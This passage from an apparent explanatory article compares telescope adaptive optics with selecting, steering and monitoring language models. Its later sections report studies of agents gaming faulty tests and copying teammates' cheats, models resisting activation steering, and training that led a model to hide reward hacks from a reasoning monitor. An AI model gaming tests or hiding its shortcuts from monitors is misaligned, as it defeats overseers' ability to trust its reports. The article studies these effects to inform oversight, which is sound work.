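where δu is that actuator's random push and γ sets the size of the step. If the score rose, every actuator moves further in the direction of its push. If the score fell, every actuator moves the other way.

Suppose the score rises by 3 for each unit the first actuator moves up and falls by 1 for each unit the second moves up. Pushing both up by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the rule moves both up, which is wrong for the second. Pushing the first up and the second down by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. With γ set to 1, the updates from these two trials add up to 0.06 for the first actuator and −0.02 for the second. Their ratio, 3 to −1, gives the direction in which the score improves fastest. A single step often moves some actuators the wrong way, but the steps follow this direction on average.

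The number of trials grows with the number of actuators because each trial yields only one number, the quality score. The GRAVITY+ wavefront sensor, by contrast, measures 2,480 slopes per frame, enough to calculate the whole correction. A controller that tests N actuators one at a time needs N trials for every step. Pushing all the actuators randomly at once gives a rough direction in a single trial, but it mixes each actuator's effect with the effects of the others. In theory, this takes √N times as many steps as a method that knows exactly how each actuator affects the score. If that method would need 10 steps for 100 actuators, testing one actuator at a time would take 1,000 trials and random pushes about 100.

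Vorontsov and colleagues tested correction by a quality score with a liquid-crystal device that had up to 127 elements, using the laser power that passed through a pinhole as the score. Correction was faster with 7 or 19 elements than with 127, but the speed hardly changed between 37 and 127. It took 80 to 100 steps to reach 80% of the best score. A small deformable mirror with a separate tilt mirror settled in 50 to 60 steps, or about 40 milliseconds.

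Each run with the liquid-crystal device ended with a different pattern and roughly the same high score, so the search was finding local peaks. A theorem about where the highest point lies does not guarantee that a search will reach it. The average final score was still 2.4 times what the team had expected from a flat setting. This was probably because the search also corrected flaws in the system's own lenses and mirrors, which suggests that a score can help correct errors nobody has identified.

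### Sampling several answers and keeping the best

The simplest counterpart for a language model is best-of-n sampling. The program sends the same prompt to the model n times, with random sampling so that the answers differ. A reward model then scores each answer, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. The reward model is usually a language model trained to give each answer a single number, using pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred.

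Each reply requires n generations and n scorings. The program can run them in parallel, so the delay grows less than the computation does. Unlike the steps of the mirror's search, the samples are independent of one another, so the returns diminish quickly. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution and the score is perfect, the best of 4 averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 averages 1.77 and the best of 100 averages 2.51.

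An imperfect score does worse. If a model answers a maths question correctly 10% of the time, sixteen samples include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, but the program still has to pick it out. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the share of questions with a correct answer among the samples, minus the share for which the program selects one.

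Better scoring narrows the gap. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) compares selection methods on the MATH-500 set of maths problems, with 4 to 64 answers per problem from Llama-3.1-70B. Choosing by the combined score of many weak verifiers gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for language-model judges. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports that a verifier that scores all the candidates together improved best-of-64 accuracy on hard maths problems by up to 6% over strong alternatives. For agents, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) found that finer scores, repeated evaluation and separate criteria all helped.

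But *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (November 2026) found that selection fell further behind sampling as the number of candidates grew, even with a recent verification method. Part of the error was a bias that remained at high computing budgets, and the team's improved method did not remove it.

### Guiding the text while the model writes it

Best-of-n wastes computation on answers that go wrong in the first sentence. Reward-guided decoding instead uses the score during generation. In its ideal form, it multiplies the model's probability for each complete answer by e^(λr), where r is the answer's reward and λ sets the strength, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If two answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 2, a λ of 1 changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45.

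Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) why nobody can do this exactly. To choose even one token, the program would have to add up the weighted probabilities of every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 tokens left to write, there are 10¹⁰⁰ continuations.

Practical methods use a verifier to judge unfinished text. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) describes one in which the verifier estimates, after each token, the probability that the text has gone wrong. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the program deletes the last few tokens and the model generates replacements. With a limit of four deletions of four tokens each, this adds at most 16 generated tokens, plus a verifier check for each token.

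In tests with the code-writing model CodeLlama, a threshold of 0.1 always gave better accuracy than 0.5, so backtracking early worked better. Deeper verifiers were no better than one with a single linear layer. The team suspected that CodeLlama itself had become the bottleneck, since every unnecessary deletion gave it another chance to make a mistake.

### Regenerating until a judge is satisfied

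An operator can also have a judge accept or reject each answer, and have the model try again after every rejection. The model needs fewer attempts on average when the judge accepts answers more often, but the accepted answer is less likely to be right if the judge often accepts wrong ones.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, reports that a language model checking MATH-500 answers accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. In another test, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The table shows what these rates imply if attempts are independent.

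| Judge | Model's chance of a right answer | Average attempts until acceptance | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient language model | 50% | 1.7 | 71% |
| Lenient language model | 10% | 2.6 | 22% |
| Strict reward model | 50% | 3.2 | 97% |
| Strict reward model | 10% | 12.7 | 77% |

Allowing more attempts doesn't improve the last column. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes this point for programs checked by unit tests. Any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits accuracy, however many samples the model draws. The limit is lowest on hard questions, where most attempts are wrong. The strict judge's figures are probably optimistic, because the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted and may have been easy to spot.

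Some judges accept answers with no content. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3-70B, used as a verifier, marked single symbols or generic opening phrases as correct 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Both models are old, but the survey also notes that larger judges are not reliably safer.

A loop that only accepts or rejects answers discards most of what the judge finds. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) proposes returning these findings, such as a failed test case or an unsupported step, to the model so that it can repair the answer. The repaired versions then compete with the originals, because a repair can make an answer worse. This is closer to using a wavefront sensor, because the judge describes the fault as well as grading the answer.

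### What happens as selection gets stronger

Under the sharpness theorem, no distorted image can score higher than the correct one. No such theorem covers reward models, which learn from a limited set of examples. Some bad answers may therefore score higher than every good one, and drawing more samples makes the program more likely to find them.

Suppose a reward model is accurate except on the top-scoring 5% of answers, which it badly overrates. A single sample falls in that group 5% of the time, compared with 51% for the highest-scoring of 14 samples and 92% for the highest-scoring of 50. A reward model can therefore be accurate on nearly all answers and still be wrong about most of those it selects.

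Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then selected answers by a proxy's score and measured the true score of those answers.

Their formula uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection moves the distribution of answers from the model's usual one. For best-of-n it is

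KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in the true score was

R = d(α − βd)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. The gain rises, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls. The table uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Samples | 1 | 4 | 16 | 147 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in true score | 0 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

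On this curve, selecting from 60,000 samples gives about the same true score as selecting from four. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results from up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better true scores. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence.

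Random noise alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real, so selection never does harm. The true score falls only if errors become more common or more severe among the highest proxy scores.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, as n increases in best-of-n, the average true score changes direction at most once. It may only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods, but the theorem also allows steady improvement, so whether the score declines depends on the reward model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs worst-case problems in which the loss grows at least as fast as the reward model's error times √n, so quadrupling the number of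 samples doubles this minimum loss.

The amount of training data also limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that it grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the data limit on the gain by only 41%. Allowing K to grow beyond log M mostly risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The team tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted very well. These experiments, like those of Gao and colleagues, used a model in place of people, so they give weaker evidence about where the peak lies for human judgments.

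### Selecting less aggressively

One remedy is to stop before the peak. Khalaf and colleagues collected answers that had both a proxy score and a true score, and calculated the number of samples at which the true score stops rising. They also tested a softer rule, which picks each sampled answer with a probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is its proxy score. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and a λ of 1, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. When λ is 0, every answer is equally likely, and when λ is very large, the rule always picks the top-scoring one. Lowering λ is like lowering the gain of a telescope's loop when the sensor is noisy.

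In one experiment, the team made the proxy wrong on only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With the best λ, the softer rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. With trained proxies, it reached the peak in true reward and avoided the decline that followed. When a proxy consistently ranked answers in reverse order, the best setting was to ignore the proxy. But the calibration needs some true scores, so an operator must still pay for expert grading or a more reliable judge.

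Other remedies change the score. An operator can combine several reward models, or subtract an allowance for uncertainty so that unreliable high scores count for less. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts such an allowance using a single reward model, and notes that combining models reduces the exploitation of their errors but does not eliminate it. That fits the earlier evidence that models share many mistakes.

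More checks by the same verifier may not help either. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies programming requests that contain a false premise. The verifier writes tests for choosing among 64 candidate solutions. If the false premise has influenced the tests, they favour solutions with the same mistake. On one set of programming problems, even the largest number of tests reduced these wrong selections only modestly.

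### Where the highest score is the right answer

Formal proof checking comes closest to matching the sharpness theorem's guarantee. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the theorem as written is true, so more sampling cannot make the program settle on a convincing but invalid proof. A model that finds a valid proof in 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of finding one in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500.

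But a proof checker gives less guidance than a sharpness score. Moving the mirror slightly towards the right shape usually raises the sharpness, so the computer can search by fitting a parabola or following the slope. A pass-or-fail verdict gives no such direction, because it is the same for a proof with one small gap and for complete nonsense. The checker's error messages may still help the model repair the proof.

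Exact checks also exist for some narrower tasks. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) compares language-model judges with a fixed program that checks answers to causal questions against a given causal graph. The program checks each candidate answer in milliseconds. On 498 questions, a judge with 12 billion parameters gave 78% of the candidates its highest score, so it could hardly distinguish between them. A judge with 72 billion parameters wrote detailed and relevant criticisms, but the answers it selected were no more accurate than the most common answer to each question.

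If no exact check exists, an operator can still have people grade the answers selected at several values of n, and stop increasing n when the grades stop improving. The operator needs to repeat the grading when the model or users' requests change.

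## When the system reacts to being measured and corrected

An astronomer can predict what a correction will do because moving the mirror doesn't change the air. At each moment the residual is

e = φ − m

where φ is the distortion from the air and m is the mirror's correction. Whatever value the controller chooses for m, φ stays the same. In the vocabulary of causal models, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, apply to neural networks, φ is exogenous. It affects other quantities in the system, but none of them affects it.

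Astronomers rely on the fact that adaptive optics doesn't change the turbulence it corrects. The Large Binocular Telescope's program for setting gains can evaluate untried gains on past turbulence only because the same turbulence would have crossed the telescope at any gain. Parts of the telescope do react to the correction loop. The pyramid sensor's response rises as the correction improves, and a faster tilt loop made the mirror's support vibrate. But neither reaction changes the air, and engineers can measure both.

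Unlike the atmosphere, a language model can react to being measured and corrected. Later layers can cancel part of a steering vector, and a faulty output can lead to more faults when a model reads it. Both can happen while the weights stay fixed, so an operator can stop them by removing the steering vector or the faulty text. Training on a monitor's scores can also change the weights, and that change carries over to every later conversation.

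### What pushback does to a loop

Suppose a system cancels a fraction ρ of every correction. The residual becomes

e = φ − (1 − ρ)m

With an error of 100 and ρ at 0.7, a correction of 100 leaves 70. An open loop stops there. An integrator measures the remaining 70 and keeps correcting, but at a gain of 0.5 each cycle removes only 15% of the remaining error instead of 50%. To remove all of it, m has to reach 333. That may exceed the range of a mirror's actuators, and in a language model a stronger correction usually has more side effects.

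If ρ is greater than 1, the correction increases the error, and the integrator then applies a larger correction in the same direction. At ρ = 1.2, the error grows by 10% per cycle.

### Self-repair inside a fixed model

Researchers found this kind of resistance when they disabled parts of language models to learn what each part did. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token a score called a logit. Each layer contributes an amount to that score that researchers can calculate. Disabling a layer should therefore lower the favoured token's score by at least that amount, and by more if later layers depended on its results.

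McGrath and colleagues disabled attention layers, which mix information between positions in the text, one at a time in a model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and disabled each layer by replacing its output with its output on unrelated prompts. The score of the model's favoured token usually fell by less than the layer's own contribution. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more than before, and other layers that normally lower the token's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost score.

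Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect in several families and sizes of model when they disabled single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's whole contribution. In those cases, disabling the head improved the prediction, which corresponds to a ρ above 1.

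Some of this self-repair is simple arithmetic. Models rescale their activations to a standard size before calculating the final scores. Removing one contribution usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of it to this step, which involves no mechanism for detecting damage.

The 70% figure comes from disabling a head, not from steering, so an operator can't use it to predict how much of a steering vector's effect will remain. But if steering meets similarly irregular pushback, a correction calculated in advance can cancel only the average. PID Steering has this limitation because its vectors are fixed. The smallest-change rule can respond to pushback that shows up in its probe's reading at the next layer, but not to changes in other directions or after the last layer it steers.

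### Models that recover from steering in mid-answer

Resistance can also appear in the text a model writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to explain subjects ranging from mathematics to housekeeping. While each model wrote, the team steered every token towards an unrelated concept. A second language model divided each reply wherever the steered model had explicitly started again, and scored every attempt out of 100. The team set the steering strong enough to lower the average score of first attempts to about 30.

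In one example, the team asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability while steering it towards the topic of human body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which included an irrelevant reference to a law of optics.

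| Model and condition | Replies that started again | Replies that started again and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters | at most 1.2% | under 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, with 26 internal features switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, with a prompt to get back on track if it strayed | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Without steering, none of 7,892 replies started again. The 26 features differed in activity between relevant and irrelevant answers. Switching off random features instead did not reduce recovery, so the 26 probably play some part in it.

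The restart seems to depend mostly on the visible text. When the team copied the beginning of a steered reply into an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B, the model started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. With the steering still on, it started again in 2% to 3% of comparable cases, and about half of those attempts succeeded. A model can therefore correct itself from the text it has already written, but steering makes this harder.

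The reason relevance improves after a restart is less clear. Across 447 cases, steered continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no introductory text and 30.4 when they followed a relevant passage from an unsteered answer. The model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. Having relevant text to continue from explains about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model.

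A recovery rate of 3.8% is a minor obstacle to steering, but the method counts only explicit restarts and misses replies that drift back to the subject without comment. The jump from under 1% also comes from a single large model, so it may reflect that model's training or design instead of its size. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of size better by comparing three sizes within one family. It found that a common steering method had less effect on refusals as the models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

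A model that can detect steering does not necessarily resist it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes fine-tuning seven models to report when someone was steering them. The best model detected 95.5% of cases involving concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms. Yet on a test of factual questions, the fine-tuned models were 4 to 25 percentage points more susceptible to steering than before fine-tuning.

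McKenzie and colleagues note that recovery could protect a model against harmful steering but also interfere with steering meant to make it safer. They steered models only toward irrelevant concepts, so how often models recover from safety steering is unknown. For now, an operator has to test each steering vector on the model that will use it and score the finished replies. A reading taken just after the steered layer would miss both self-repair in later layers and corrections later in the reply.

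### When one output becomes another input

A blurred frame from a telescope's camera doesn't make the next frame blurrier. But a language model's earlier sentences are part of the input for its next one, and agents that work in teams read one another's files and messages. A fault in this text can spread without any change in the models' weights.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how cheating spreads in this way. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for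 example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's model gpt-5.6-luna. In the team experiments, each agent could open a record of the programs its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled a program accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it failed.

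Describing this check was enough to cause cheating. When Vaid told single agents that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, even though the record was empty. Among agents on teams that also had an empty record but were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

Agents were much more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate do it. In a three-round experiment, 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat in the record, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna from several experiments with slightly different instructions, so small differences between rows mean little.

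| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by teammates | 7% |
| A cheat labelled accepted | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat | 76% |
| An unlabelled cheat and one warning from an honest agent | 15% |
| An unlabelled cheat and two warnings | 3% |

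The AI reviewer was an excellent monitor by the usual measures, approving only 1 of 172 cheating programs. But the rejected programs stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 other agents who then read them cheated too.

Vaid suggests that an accepted label may work as permission, since agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Vaid's other explanation is that the record shows agents how to pass a test that no correct program can pass, which would explain why so many copied cheats labelled rejected. Both effects are probably real. Changing only the label made a large difference to copying, so seeing the method can't be the whole explanation. A probe on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, read somewhat higher for permission when the cheat carried an accepted label (0.49 against 0.35 without one), but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

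A low rate of cheating by single agents can therefore be misleading. If 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one will. If a check then accepts that cheat and the others read it, most of the team may follow.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled programs from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest work. On one programming problem, the share of cheaters among the remaining agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, an average increase of about 40% per round, whereas a stable control loop makes an error smaller on each pass. When the honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

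The effect sometimes carried over to new work. In one experiment, agents solved a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a fresh conversation may remove most of the influence, much as resetting a controller clears its accumulated errors.

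A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's older gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere. Vaid's experiments also used only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

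The timing of a correction mattered. After one warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid recommends running hidden tests and getting honest agents' warnings to the team before the system accepts any work. Deleting rejected cheats from the record seems an obvious next step, but Vaid leaves it for future research. It would remove the example that agents copy, but would not help if they found the same trick independently.

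### When training acts on the monitor's reading

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program calculates a reward, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of output that earned more reward more likely. If the reward includes a penalty based on a monitor's score, it has the form

R = R_task − λM

where M is the monitor's score and λ is the size of the penalty.

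Suppose the monitor reads the model's written reasoning and scores 1 if the model mentions taking a shortcut. An honest attempt earns an average task reward of 0.4, and a shortcut earns 1. With λ at 0.8, a shortcut that the model mentions earns only 0.2 after the penalty, less than an honest attempt, but one that it doesn't mention still earns 1. Raising λ lowers the reward only for mentioned shortcuts. Training may find the honest behaviour first, particularly if the model rarely leaves shortcuts out of its reasoning, but taking shortcuts without mentioning them earns the highest reward.

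Google found this effect when it analysed an existing training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any production model. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes the analysis in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

During training, the frequency of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61%. A monitor that counted those words would have recorded a large improvement, but features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

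Together, the two increases would mean roughly four times as many unmentioned shortcuts. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, it left 112 unmentioned. If the total then rose by 26%, to 1,260, it left about 459 unmentioned at the end. This is only an estimate, because the 26% describes features of the solutions and is not a direct count of shortcuts.

In a comparable run, after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. It is less clear whether this pressure also caused the 26% rise, since models can learn more shortcuts during training without it.

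OpenAI had reported a similar result in 2025. As Vaid summarises it, Baker and colleagues showed that a monitor reading a model's reasoning could detect reward hacking in programming tasks. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and optimised strongly, the model continued to cheat, but its reasoning no longer showed that it intended to.

Non-common-path errors remain in a telescope's image even when its sensor reads zero, which makes them the nearest equivalent in adaptive optics to AI faults that a monitor misses. But their size depends on the lenses and mirrors, and running the correction loop longer doesn't increase it, whereas further optimisation in training can widen the gap between the monitor's reading and the actual fault.

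### Keeping monitors out of training

The most direct remedy is to leave the monitor's score out of the reward. Developers then lose a signal that could help train away the faults the monitor detects. The Google and OpenAI results suggest that this tradeoff is worthwhile for written reasoning, which can change without any change in the behaviour it describes. They are weaker evidence about penalties on final outputs, where the monitor may be detecting the fault itself.

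Leaving a model's reasoning out of the reward doesn't completely isolate it from the effects of training. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which penalising only a model's final actions also made its reasoning less revealing, including on tasks outside the training set. This is plausible because the same weights produce the reasoning and the actions. Developers therefore need to check whether a reasoning monitor still works after training, even if they never trained against it.

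They can do so with monitors or tests that they hold back for evaluation. AI evaluators similarly hold back test questions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, keeps its questions private so that they don't enter training data and get memorised. But there is little direct evidence on how well held-back monitors work.

A held-back monitor also has to read something that is still informative after training. In the run that Google analysed, a second monitor of the written reasoning would have missed many of the same shortcuts because the model no longer mentioned them, but the increase in shortcuts was visible in the solutions. For programming tasks, a developer could therefore pair a monitor of the reasoning with hidden tests of the code.

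Using the held-back monitor to choose between models weakens it too. Suppose it misses a certain fault 10% of the time, and a developer retrains a faulty model until the monitor passes it. If retraining never removes the fault and the monitor's mistakes are independent, there is an 88% chance that one of the first 20 versions will pass. This is the same problem as selecting answers by an imperfect score, only slower. A developer can limit it by recording how often the team consults the monitor and replacing it after a set number of decisions.
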